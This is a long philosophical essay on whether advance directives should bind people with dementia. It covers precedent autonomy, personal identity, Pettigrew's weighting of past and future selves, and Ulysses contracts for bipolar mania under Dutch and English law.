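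Dworkin describes autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character or conviction. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska points out that this combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to carry them out in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can damage the second much more than the first. A patient whose short-term memory is failing may be too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter, yet still value her family. Jaworska holds that the convictions matter most for autonomy and that a surrogate can help the patient act on them.

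This is a good answer to Dworkin as long as the surrogate carries out the patient's judgment and does not supply it. Taking a willing volunteer to the research ward clearly meets that condition. A decision about antibiotics requires more interpretation, because the surrogate must infer from a woman's attachment to her family that she has reason to go on living. That inference seems safe if nothing else she values counts against it, but less safe if her remaining values conflict and she cannot say which matters more.

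Following a patient's present values can mean letting the patient die. Jaworska describes Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had found it unacceptable to take his own life or to withhold lifesaving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease undermined his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs faded. Grieving for his wife, he said he was ready to die. If he had once signed a directive demanding every available treatment, anyone who would treat Margo because present values have authority would have to take his readiness to die just as seriously, provided it expresses something he values. People who would treat both patients may be responding to the value of life rather than the authority of the present self.

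Some accounts set a lower threshold for giving present wishes authority. According to Franklin-Hall, Jaworska later lowered hers from valuing to caring, which requires a sustained pattern of emotion but no judgment about what is good. For the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, much of the point of autonomy is controlling one's own experience through one's own choices. Many patients can do this even if they have only preferences, and on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, almost anyone with independent interests would meet her threshold. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients keep some right to make choices in the present because choosing gives them a "sense of liberty." A defender of directives can value this liberty and still think that convictions matter more than preferences.

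Franklin-Hall uses the case of a Ms. Bell to show a problem with any sharp threshold. She used to care about keeping certain heirlooms in her family, but now that she has dementia she joyfully gives them to neighbors and friends. Suppose that at eighty-five she has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about other things. On Jaworska's later view, her old wish has no bearing on her interests at that point. Suppose that by eighty-eight she can no longer care about anything. On the same view, her old wish now counts again. It seems strange that the wish should stop mattering for three years and then matter again, when her attitude to the heirlooms has not changed in that time.

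Jaworska has softened the threshold in one respect. In an unpublished paper summarized in her encyclopedia entry, she argues that some patients who have lost the capacities of a person still have interests strong enough to prevail over their earlier ones. She reasons that a period of dementia at the end does limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the patient now could lose her life altogether. Her view of contented patients who can no longer value anything is therefore close to Dresser's. But Jaworska compares what is at stake for the earlier and later selves, whereas Dresser doesn't think the earlier interests bear on the decision at all.

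### Losing values and choosing them

Even if Jaworska is right that many patients can value, a defender of directives can object to how their values changed, as Jongsma (2020) does in *Losing Rather than Choosing*. Sergeant reports her example of an athlete who loses the ability to run in an accident, then decides to stop valuing running and develops new values. The athlete chose how to respond to his loss, but patients with dementia do not choose what they forget, so Jongsma denies that the values they still express should take priority over those in their directives. Dennis McKerlie, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, says of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind".

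Jongsma and her colleagues also doubt that many patients have values. They think values develop over time and require reflection, so these patients have only passing wishes. Sergeant prefers the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which people value something if they believe it is valuable, treat it as a reason for action, and feel emotions about it that they consider appropriate. The woman who volunteered for research probably meets these conditions, and Sergeant thinks even Margo does, because she regularly seeks out the things she enjoys. That stretches the account somewhat, since people can regularly seek out things they merely like.

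Sergeant's main reply is that people don't choose most of their values, but get them from parents, schools, chance meetings and the society around them. We respect those values because people affirm them as their own, not because they chose them after long reflection. He argues that if patients with dementia can also affirm values, a disease's role in forming those values is no reason to override them.

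Sergeant supports this with the case of Carl, a sixty-year-old teacher. As a teenager, Carl helped care for his grandmother Diana, who had dementia and eventually stopped recognizing him. After her death, he decided he never wanted to reach that point and told his doctor he would want no life-extending care if he did. A few years later, a car crash damaged his memory and he forgot Diana's illness entirely. When his doctor reminded him of his earlier wishes, Carl said that whether he could recognize his family should no longer affect his end-of-life care. He now cared more about being comfortable and enjoying the experiences he had left. Carl chose neither the crash nor the forgetting, yet Sergeant thinks it clear that his doctor should follow his new wishes.

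Almost everyone will agree that the doctor should listen to Carl, but Sergeant acknowledges that Carl still has decision-making capacity after the crash. A competent adult may withdraw a directive for a bad reason or none, so Carl's competence is enough to explain why the doctor should listen. The case refutes the broad claim that a change of values counts only if the person chose it, but it cannot show that an unchosen change should prevail once someone has lost capacity.

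In Sergeant's second version, Carl gradually loses the same memories to Alzheimer's disease instead of a crash. He is no longer afraid of dementia. He spends time with other patients, listens to the birds and reads the newspaper, and he says life is simpler but he has learned to enjoy what remains. He may also have lost the capacity to decide about his care. Sergeant concludes that the doctor should respect his present values here too, because it didn't matter in the crash case that Carl hadn't chosen to lose his memories. But the second version changes Carl's competence as well as the cause of his memory loss. Someone who thinks the doctor should respect Carl's present values in the first case because he was competent can consistently reach the opposite conclusion in the second.

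Franklin-Hall better explains what competence contributes. In his view, a person's present values normally replace their old ones because the person is "answerable" for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask them why they changed their mind. To be answerable, they must still be able to understand and appreciate what they used to value, but they need not have chosen to give it up. A busy man who lets the ideals of his youth fade without ever deciding to is answerable as long as he could have thought them over. A woman with amnesia who remembers nothing of her past but is otherwise unimpaired is also answerable, because someone can tell her what used to matter to her and she can consider it afresh.

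By this test, Carl's wishes after the crash replace his old ones, because he has heard what he used to want and rejected it. The result in the Alzheimer's case depends on facts that Sergeant does not specify. Suppose Carl's daughter tells him about Diana and asks whether he minds that he may one day stop recognizing his own family. If he follows the explanation and isn't troubled, he has reconsidered the matter, perhaps even if he would fail a formal test of capacity. If he can no longer grasp why it would trouble anyone, he has lost the value to the disease without reconsidering it. His remark that life is simpler now suggests that he can still compare his present with his past, which makes him an unusually favorable example.

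Sergeant is therefore right that a value can deserve respect without having been chosen. Jongsma's distinction is still partly right, because losing the ability to think about a value differs from deciding against it, or even drifting away from it. Franklin-Hall thinks the patient's present concerns also count in such cases, so he does not conclude that the earlier value must be followed.

Sergeant's further answer to the objection about competence is that autonomy comes in degrees. Patients vary in how well they understand a decision, how free they are from outside control, and how much they plan. Tests of capacity draw a line across this range, often arbitrarily, and a patient just below the line still has some autonomy for others to respect. Sergeant compares such patients to young children, whose preferences doctors should take seriously even though the children cannot yet make fully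 autonomous decisions. The comparison supports giving weight to a patient's wishes but not treating them as decisive, because adults regularly listen to children and then overrule them on important medical decisions.

Sergeant would rely on surrogates instead of directives. They would ask what the patient would want "right now" if she had the capacity to express it, drawing on conversation, observation and what they know of her past. This departs from the usual form of substituted judgment, which looks back to the patient before her illness. If a patient is so ill that nobody can interpret her values, a directive could inform the surrogate, but carers should act on it only if it fits her present interests. Sergeant admits that the task would burden families, but notes that interpreting a directive can be just as hard.

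The question he wants surrogates to ask is ambiguous. If they imagine Carl regaining only his ability to speak fluently, he would presumably ask to live. If they imagine him also regaining his memory of Diana and his ability to think about his future, he might repeat his original instruction. The answer therefore depends largely on which of Carl's losses surrogates choose to imagine away.

### Food, comfort and a graded compromise

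Pope and colleagues mainly discuss a later stage, when a patient may open her mouth for a spoon but cannot say whether she wants to live. They argue that such a patient has not changed her mind about her directive, and that her apparent desire to eat is neither one of her values nor even a choice. And because she is the same person who wrote the directive, treating her as she is now includes treating her as someone who has that directive.

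Jaworska's test supports part of this reply. Reaching for soup expresses a desire, but it doesn't suggest that the patient would think it a mistake to stop wanting soup. The reply is less effective against Dresser, who can agree that the patient has not changed her mind. Dresser claims that a hungry patient has an interest in eating whether or not she has any opinion about her directive.

The directive that Pope and colleagues helped to draft includes an option they call minimal comfort feeding, which means giving just enough food and drink to prevent discomfort. Patients fed this way survive for weeks or a few months, whereas many live for months or even years under the more common practice of offering as much as they can take comfortably. Pope and colleagues claim that minimal comfort feeding avoids the conflict between the earlier and later selves because it meets the present patient's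 needs. That is plausible if all she needs is relief from discomfort, but a patient who looks forward to her meals or her daughter's visits loses something by dying sooner.

Paul Menzel, one of Pope's co-authors, and the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock have defended a graded compromise. They would give a directive more weight as the dementia advances and the patient's interest in staying alive diminishes, rather than fix a single point at which the earlier self takes over. Margo, who enjoys her days, would have a strong claim to antibiotics despite her directive, while Margot Bentley, who was unresponsive for years, would have had a strong claim to have hers followed. The compromise also avoids the odd result in Ms. Bell's case, because an old value never drops out of consideration and then returns.

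A graded approach gives the least protection to the people who most want to avoid the middle stage of dementia. In Dworkin's version of the case, Margo's directive covered exactly the contented life she came to lead, and a graded approach would give it little weight for as long as that life lasted. Carers would also need a way to judge how strong a patient's interest in living is. If they go by enjoyment, as Dresser's view suggests, a cheerful patient who no longer values anything has a strong interest in staying alive. If they go by what she values, as Jaworska's 1999 account suggests, her interest is weak and her directive prevails.

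## Whether the two selves are one person, and how much a dropped value counts

Dworkin and most of his critics assume that the woman who signs an advance directive is the same person as the patient whose doctors later read it. If she isn't, the directive is one person's decision about someone else's treatment, and it has no more authority than a refusal signed by the patient's neighbor.

### The identity objection

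The objection starts from the theory that psychology, rather than the body, makes someone the same person over time. Its best-known source is the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two selves are psychologically connected if direct links join them, such as when the later self remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her plans, or keeps her beliefs. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of such links runs from one to the other, even if no link joins them directly. A man of seventy may remember nothing about being ten, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten.

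Dresser used a theory of this kind in 1986, alongside her argument about present interests. The reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that Alzheimer's disease can change a patient's psychology so drastically that the earlier individual no longer exists, so decisions about the patient should not be based on the interests of someone who used to have the same body. *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie 2024) notes that on Parfit's view, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment would not be self-determining once the patient had lost psychological continuity.

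One difficulty for the objection is that dementia usually develops gradually. Margo believes and wants much the same things from one day to the next, so a chain of links may run back to the day she signed her directive. A defender of the objection can insist that every link be strong. But in a patient with very severe dementia, even the links between one day and the next may be weak. If weak links mean a new individual, she is a new individual each day, and there is no lasting patient to protect.

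Changes of value raise a similar problem. Gligorov and Vitrano point out that, if psychology determines identity, large shifts in values, preferences and long-term plans could mean that the original person is gone. A man who converts to a religion might then become a new person, who never married his wife or borrowed from his bank. Almost nobody accepts this, so it must take much more change than a conversion to end a person's existence.

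In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defends directives by setting a high threshold for the loss of identity. He argues that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person in the philosophical sense, meaning a being with capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness. If only damage that severe can end someone's identity, it leaves no new person whose rights the directive could violate, and doctors don't have to choose between one person's wishes and another's life.

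In a 1990 book, Buchanan and Dan Brock added that the earlier person has something like a property right over a successor who is not a person, much as people have a say over their own corpses. They agreed that nobody could have such a right over a successor who was still a person. The comparison is least convincing for the patients in dispute, because a corpse feels nothing, whereas Margo enjoys her days. Buchanan and Brock also allowed others to override the right to achieve a very important good or avoid an important harm. If a contented patient's survival is such a good, the right does not require her doctors to withhold antibiotics.

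Rutenkröger (2025), in *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, turns the objection against Dresser. About a third of older patients hospitalized with pneumonia show at least one symptom of delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness. If dementia turned the original Margo into Margo 2, then delirium could turn Margo 2 into Margo 3, who might suffer badly and enjoy nothing. Doctors who treat the pneumonia for Margo 2's sake may only keep the body alive for Margo 3. Rutenkröger concludes that the directive should prevail, partly because the original Margo owned the body first.

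Having the body first is a weak claim to owning it, because if psychological changes can produce new people, the first owner may have been a small child. And a patient who recovers from delirium after two days has surely not been replaced by a new person twice. Rutenkröger's better point is that a patient like Margo has uncertain and often poor prospects. But that is a reason for doctors to hesitate over treating her whether or not she is still the same person, and even if she never wrote a directive.

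Another reply denies that we are essentially persons. David DeGrazia argues that if we are essentially conscious minds of some simpler kind, someone can lose the capacities of a person and still exist. Most families think similarly. A daughter who visits a mother with dementia believes that her mother is still alive and is the person she is visiting.

The identity objection is a problematic way to defend contented patients, because it also calls into question their marriages, debts and family ties, and it may not defeat the directive even if the two selves are different people. But people who reject the objection can still accept that the links between the two selves have become very weak, and that this weakness matters.

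### Weak ties and time-relative interests

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan grants that someone who develops Alzheimer's disease remains the same individual, but he asks how much reason the earlier and later selves have to care about each other. People normally have a special concern for their own past and future, which philosophers call prudential concern. He thinks this concern should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken.

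He calls an interest measured this way a time-relative interest. Its strength depends on how good or bad an outcome would be, and on how closely the person now is tied to her later self at the time of the outcome. Suppose a further year of life would be worth 10 to whoever lives it, and we could rate ties from 0 to 1. A healthy woman whose ties to the coming year rate 0.9 would have an interest of 9 in living through it. A patient who plans nothing and will remember nothing might have ties of 0.2 and an interest of 2. No such scale exists, but the example illustrates how two people can have unequal interests in the same good.

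Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, discusses a case McMahan uses, in which a woman in the very early stages of Alzheimer's has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. She thinks living on in a demented state would be horribly degrading and worse than ceasing to exist, though she accepts that her life is worth living while she remains competent. McMahan would follow her advance directive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because her competent self is rational and autonomous, and accounts for the longer and more substantial part of a closely unified life. He also thinks that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live.

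Ott objects that weak ties should also reduce the authority of the directive. If the woman who wrote it and the patient are only loosely connected, she has little stake in what happens to the patient. McMahan could reply that the woman cares about her own long life and how it ends, rather than about the patient's experiences. That is reasonable, but it makes her interest very like one of Dworkin's critical interests. McMahan would then need to justify discounting the patient's interest for weak ties while counting the earlier woman's interest in full.

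DeGrazia tries to give the earlier self a larger stake by suggesting that she has good reason to care about the patient if she sees the period of dementia as a true stage in the story of her life. Jaworska objects in her encyclopedia entry that prudential concern is a requirement of rationality rather than a choice. A person can't acquire a stake in a stranger's future by including the stranger in her life story. DeGrazia's suggestion would also give the least authority to some of the people who feel most strongly about dementia. A woman who signs a directive because the patient "wouldn't really be me" has left the patient out of her story, so she doesn't gain the extra stake that DeGrazia offers.

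Jaworska's comparison of what is at stake for each self is more useful here because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a new individual has come into existence. If the earlier self wanted to die only to avoid complicating relationships with relatives she didn't much care about, her wish should not override the patient's substantial interest in living. The comparison doesn't make the hard cases any easier.

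### The Russian nobleman

Parfit also described a case in which nobody is ill. Pettigrew (2018) retells it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and names the characters. Pyotr, a nineteenth-century Russian count, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He is a socialist, and he signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can void the document. Pyotr has seen many young socialists turn bourgeois, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void it. Years later, he has become bourgeois, as he feared. When his father dies, he asks Anna to void the document so that he can keep the land.

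Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, although the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man who received the promise. The older Pyotr therefore cannot release Anna from it, just as a son cannot release his father from a promise the father made to the son's mother.

People who favor the later self find this case difficult because Anna made her promise for exactly this situation. If the older Pyotr can cancel it just by asking, it was worthless from the start, and the younger Pyotr was foolish to rely on it. Many people also feel that Anna would betray someone by giving in.

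Pyotr's case is just as difficult for people who favor the earlier self. The older Pyotr is healthy, competent and able to explain himself, and he may have learned something about farming or revolutions. Dworkin's theory doesn't support holding him to his earlier decision, because it lets a person who is still in charge of his life replace such decisions. And if Pyotr can bind himself in this way, so can any twenty-five-year-old who has strong opinions and a spouse who can be relied on to enforce them later.

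Parfit's explanation also has the awkward consequence that if the older Pyotr is a different person, he is the one who inherits, and the young socialist gave away another man's land. The explanation denies the later self the power to cancel a promise because the two selves are different people, whereas in dementia the same claim undermines the earlier self's authority.

Reversing Pyotr's politics suggests a different explanation. Suppose a young reactionary makes Anna promise never to let him give the estate to the peasants, then becomes generous in middle age and asks her to release him. Many people who want Anna to refuse the socialist's older self would want her to release this man, even though the time elapsed, the promise and the distance between the selves are the same. If so, their verdict about the original case depends partly on which values they admire, or on what they think the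 peasants deserve, and it gives little support to a general right of earlier selves to bind later ones.

### Parfit's poet

Even if the two selves are one person, a value that person has dropped might or might not still count. Parfit recalled that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire entirely and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Hare asked a similar question about a boy who wants to drive trains. At eighteen, the boy has graduated in classics and is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature when someone unexpectedly offers him a job as an engine driver.

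Most people would tell Hare's young man to ignore his boyhood ambition. Richard Brandt, a defender of utilitarianism, thought it strange for anyone choosing for himself to be guided even partly by what he wanted ten years earlier. On this view, only present and future desires matter.

Much of the appeal of Brandt's view comes from desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to have ice cream tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it then. If she stops wanting it, there is no desire left to satisfy. Parfit ruled out this explanation by adding that he had wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want to later. A directive like Margo's can be unconditional in the same way, if its author wants others to follow it even when she is content.

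The main argument against Brandt relies on neutrality between times, the idea that when a desire or benefit occurs doesn't matter in itself. Thomas Nagel defended a version of this idea in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On his view, a young man who cares nothing about old age still has reason to save, because he will need the money later, and a reason he will have then is already a reason for him now. Dale Dorsey argues that people can benefit their past selves as well as their future ones. For instance, finishing a project that someone spent years on could make those years more successful.

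Anyone who counts future desires but not past ones must explain the difference. They can't say that a desire matters only while someone has it, because that would exclude future desires too. Nor can they say that satisfying a desire matters only if the person enjoys it, because many future desires concern things the person will never experience, such as how their grandchildren fare. A better answer is that we have usually been able to reconsider our past values, as Franklin-Hall's test of answerability requires, but have not yet had the chance to consider our reasons for future ones. This is a good reason to discount Parfit's youthful ambition to be a poet, but not values that a patient lost to dementia, so agreeing about Parfit's case settles little about Margo's.

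Parfit and James Griffin used an example to argue against Brandt's view. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always taken pride in facing death without religious comfort, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, but many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew thinks the example doesn't refute Brandt, because Bill's values may not have changed. He may still be an atheist who feels tempted to act against what he cares about. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who converts after a profound experience in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on her way home. Few people object when Brenda calls for a priest.

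In Pettigrew's own counterexample, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and gave up time with her friends to practice and study. Two weeks ago she stopped valuing music so intensely, and now she wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her earlier selves earned her that place through hard work, though they were working toward a life in music. Pettigrew thinks she must give their wishes some weight because of their sacrifices, just as a granddaughter should give some weight to the wishes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education.

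The obligation is stronger when the sacrifice was greater, and it disappears if the benefit was unjust. An act does not count as a sacrifice if the person expected something in return from her later self. This condition limits how far the argument extends to dementia. A woman who saved all her life for a comfortable old age expected to enjoy the money herself, so Margo may owe her less than Blandine owes the girl who stayed at home to practice.

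There is also an obvious difference between the grandmother and the young Blandine. The grandmother died still wanting her granddaughter to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up her own ambition. Pettigrew replies that we should think of a person as a group of selves, so that each earlier Blandine still held her values when she ceased to exist, as the grandmother did. This makes the comparison work, but it relies again on the separation between selves that the discussion of dropped values was supposed to avoid. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one woman who changed her mind can say that she owes her younger self nothing.

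### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew builds a general theory of choice on the idea that a person is a group of selves. The present self chooses on behalf of the whole group, and the value of an option *a* is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P^{a}(s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{s,i}\,U^{a}_{s,i}(w_s)$$

Each *s* is a way things could turn out, including what the person comes to value, and *w*ₛ is the state of the world in that case. *U* is how much her self at time *i* values choosing *a* in that world, and α is the weight she gives that self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For each possibility, she averages her selves' valuations using these weights. She then averages the results across possibilities using *P*, her present estimate of how likely each possibility is if she chooses *a*. Pettigrew would have her pick the option with the highest final average.

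Only her present beliefs enter the formula, because a rational person's current beliefs already take into account whatever was worth keeping in her old ones. Pettigrew denies that the same is true of values. If values were just beliefs about what is objectively good, a sensible person's current values would already reflect any evidence her old ones provided. Since he thinks values are subjective, he gives past values weight in their own right, but they are not binding because other claims can outweigh them.

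Aneri, one of Pettigrew's examples, has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation suits her past and present values. Police work would frustrate her at first, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects to become more conformist and enjoy it. Suppose all her selves would value the conservation job at 6, while her past and present selves value police work at 2 and her future self as a police officer would value it at 18.

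If she gives her future self a weight of 0.20 and the past and present selves a combined weight of 0.80, police work is worth

$$0.80\times 2+0.20\times 18=5.2$$

Conservation is worth 6 whatever the weights are, since all her selves agree about it. A small increase in the weight on her future self reverses the choice:

| Weight on future self | Police | Conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
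| 0.20 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 6 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 6.8 | 6 | Police |

The choice is less sensitive to the weight Aneri gives her future self if she would be only slightly happier as a police officer than as a conservation officer. If the value of police work were 7 instead of 18, that weight would have to be above 0.80 for police work to be the better choice.

All these figures depend on measuring different selves' values on a common scale, which some philosophers doubt is possible. If a future self's 18 should be a 9, the weight at which Aneri changes her choice rises from 0.25 to about 0.57. Pettigrew also acknowledges that the ranking of options can depend on how finely the chooser describes the possible outcomes. He recommends describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about.

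Pettigrew suggests several ways to decide how much weight to give our past and future selves, all based on Parfit's idea of connectedness. We may give more weight to selves who made sacrifices for us, who share our memories and beliefs, or whose values are close to ours. For example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his retired self's values are so far from his current ones that they deserve less weight. If his retired self were even more opposed to the gift, that self would get even less weight.

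But Pettigrew finds almost no rational requirements on the weights, and he describes the few constraints he accepts as closer to moral ones. He doesn't even require people to weigh all their selves equally, because that could alienate them from their own decisions. A critic can fairly object that this leaves the crucial step, choosing the weights, undecided. Anyone who already thinks Aneri should join the police can reach that answer by setting the weight at 0.30, and someone who disagrees can set it at 0.20. They can use the formula to state their disagreement precisely, but not to show that either of them is wrong.

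Weighing selves by connectedness also leads to different conclusions depending on which self is choosing. The young Fernando gives little weight to his retired self because their values are so far apart. The retired Fernando can give little weight to the young man for the same reason, and will wish he could cancel the agreement. Arif Ahmed has argued that people who discount distant selves in Parfit's way reverse their preferences over time, and that others can exploit this by offering them a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Pettigrew accepts that such people are exploitable but denies that they are irrational. Even if he is right, the theory guides each Fernando from his own point of view and doesn't establish that the young man's calculation should bind the retired one.

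Dementia makes this problem worse, because a doctor or relative has to choose for the patient and has no obvious point of view from which to set the weights. Suppose Margo's competent selves value treatment for her pneumonia at −6, her present self values it at 6, and all of them value going without it at 0. Treatment is then better if her competent selves have less than half the total weight, and worse if they have more. If every year of her life counts equally, fifty competent years outweigh five years of dementia, and her doctors should withhold the antibiotics. If the weights depend on how closely each self is connected to her present self, the competent selves may have less than half the weight, in which case her doctors should treat her.

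## Ulysses contracts and the binding of foreseen lapses

Pettigrew's formula lets the earlier and later selves each set the weights in their own favor. A more limited view allows an earlier self to bind a later one only against a lapse, meaning a temporary loss of judgment or control that the earlier self can describe beforehand. This view doesn't require a general choice between the two selves.

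The usual illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so enchantingly that sailors who hear them go to the shore and die there. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive. On Circe's advice, he has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to ignore any order to untie him. When the singing starts, he struggles to get free, but the crew keep sailing until they pass the island.

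### Self-command

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) began *The intimate contest for self-command* with Circe's warning about the Sirens. He suggested that for some purposes we should see a person as a series of selves who want different things, like the dieter who swears off dessert in the morning and orders it at night. Economists have often treated a person as a single, consistent chooser, and Schelling thought this left out a familiar part of life.

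Schelling discussed the ethical and legal sides of the subject in his 1982 Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. Self-command raises legal questions because a promise to oneself is easy to cancel. A dieter can release himself from his resolution when he orders a meal. If he wants it to hold, he needs another person or a physical obstacle to stop him.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of such arrangements in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He argued that people can make rational plans but tend to depart from them through weakness of will. If they know this about themselves, they can precommit by acting now to make a later departure harder or less appealing. For example, a smoker might tell all her friends that she is quitting, so that she will be embarrassed if she starts again. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to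 it* (2003) discusses the traditional idea that precommitment is a "cold" decision that forestalls "hot" ones later.

A smoker who sets herself a penalty for smoking can still choose to smoke. Ulysses removes his choice by having his crew tie him to the mast, and he relies on them to refuse when he orders them to release him. Psychiatric patients who sign Ulysses contracts similarly ask to be treated even if they later refuse.

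### Why the crew should not untie him

Hardly anyone thinks the crew should obey Ulysses when he orders them to untie him. One reason is that he foresaw how the song would affect him and what it would make him say, so he gave his earlier order with the later one in mind. His lapse is also temporary, so he loses his freedom only until the ship is out of earshot, and he can sail back afterwards if he still wants to.

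It also helps that other people can recognize the lapse. The crew know where the Sirens live, so they only have to judge whether Ulysses can hear the singing, not whether he is being wise. Finally, once the song has faded, Ulysses will be glad they ignored him, and he would have regretted it if they hadn't. Regret can't justify the binding by itself, since Dworkin would give blood to a competent Jehovah's Witness who accepts it but is certain to regret it the next day. But it is a way to check the earlier self's prediction. If patients usually recovered and complained that their doctors should have listened to them, we would have good reason to stop enforcing these contracts.

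The cases from earlier sections have these features to different degrees:

| Case | Foreseen | Temporary | Recognizable by others | Regretted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man with recurring mania | Yes, from past episodes | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Pyotr, the Russian count | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Margo, who has dementia | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Pyotr predicted his change of politics exactly, and Anna can easily see that it has happened. But he will live with his new values for the rest of his life and may never regret them. Margo won't recover to judge how her doctors treated her. Someone can therefore approve of tying Ulysses to the mast without thinking that Pyotr or Margo should be held to what they signed.

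### A directive for mania

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When manic, he lets strangers into his home and confronts drug dealers, and during one episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. His family notice the early signs and tell his doctors, but at that stage P refuses treatment and seems in control. The doctors usually decide that he is not ill enough to detain, and by the time they act he has already done the damage.

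For three years, P has asked doctors to detain him as soon as an episode begins. He hates compulsory treatment, but he would rather have it early than lose his possessions and harm his relationships again. Gergel and Owen propose a self-binding directive for patients like him, which would work as follows:

1. The patient writes the directive with a clinician while he is well. They make sure that he has capacity and is under no pressure, and that he is asking for treatment the clinician recommends in light of his past episodes.
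2. He lists the behaviors that mark the start of an episode, and can say how many of them must appear. P's list includes fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, going traveling and talking about philosophical questions.
3. When the behaviors appear, his doctors offer him the agreed treatment. If he refuses, they assess his capacity immediately, using what he wrote about how he behaves when he is losing it.
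4. If the assessors find that he lacks capacity, doctors detain and treat him as he requested, unless new clinical information gives them reason to change the plan. A tribunal or court oversees the treatment. The patient can also suggest how long it should last and what should bring it to an end, but these suggestions are not binding.
5. He can change or cancel the directive at any time, as long as he has capacity.

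Under this scheme, the behaviors alone never authorize treatment. P can talk about philosophy for as long as he likes, provided he has the capacity to refuse treatment when his doctors offer it.

### Capacity that comes and goes

Gergel and Owen argue that the law on advance decisions suits bipolar disorder badly because legislators designed it mainly for the end of life and for conditions such as dementia, from which people don't recover. Patients with mania often regain capacity in about a month and may then be well for a long time, so, unlike the author of a dementia directive, they can draw on past episodes when planning for the next one. P has been manic many times and doctors have treated him against his will, so he knows what he is asking for and what he is trying to avoid. Dresser's objection that people can't know what their later condition will be like therefore has little force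 in his case.

Gergel and Owen cite a study that found impaired capacity in 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. Some critics doubt that manic patients have lost capacity, because they can be articulate and quick. The impairment is closely associated with loss of insight (awareness that one is ill) and of appreciation (the ability to apply to oneself what one understands in the abstract). Between episodes, P says that during mania everything seems so real that he believes he is well and that everyone else has misdiagnosed him.

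The 97% figure comes from people who were ill enough for hospital, so it is weaker evidence about the first days of an episode, when P wants his doctors to step in. Some patients will probably still have capacity then, and under Gergel and Owen's scheme they can refuse.

Gergel and Owen also deny that mania is a kind of weakness of will. One of Elster's examples is a professor who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he won't drink and flirt too much. The professor wants to indulge and to hold back at the same time, and seeing his wife can remind him which desire he endorses. P feels no such conflict when he is manic, so reminding him of his usual priorities won't change his mind. This makes him more like Ulysses than like the professor or the dieter. It also means making his choices more expensive, which may be enough for a smoker, will do little for P.

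The scheme lets the earlier self influence the test that the later self must pass. Suppose P once listed "bible-bashing" as a warning sign and later takes up religion while he is well. Assessors who rely on his list may mistake a real change in his convictions for illness. Gergel and Owen want assessors to compare his behavior with his whole history, which should reduce such mistakes. But new values will always look suspicious when compared with someone's history, so assessors also need evidence of illness that doesn't depend on what he now believes, such as several nights without sleep.

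### Dutch law and English law

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Gloeckler and Scholten (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, describe the current rules, which are part of a law on compulsory mental health care that took effect in 2020. Someone must assess the patient's capacity when he makes the directive. He states in it when doctors should treat him against his will, what care he wants, how long they may continue, how long the directive is valid and whom they should contact. When the circumstances he described arise, an independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorize the treatment. The patient must meet the same requirements to cancel or amend the directive as he did to make it.

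Gergel and Owen criticized the earlier Dutch rules because doctors could act on the listed behaviors without finding that the patient had lost capacity. In one published example, a woman with bipolar disorder agreed to six weeks of compulsory treatment if she showed at least two of eight signs, including unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. She could have met these criteria while healthy and in a generous mood. Very few patients made directives under those rules, partly because the procedures were complicated.

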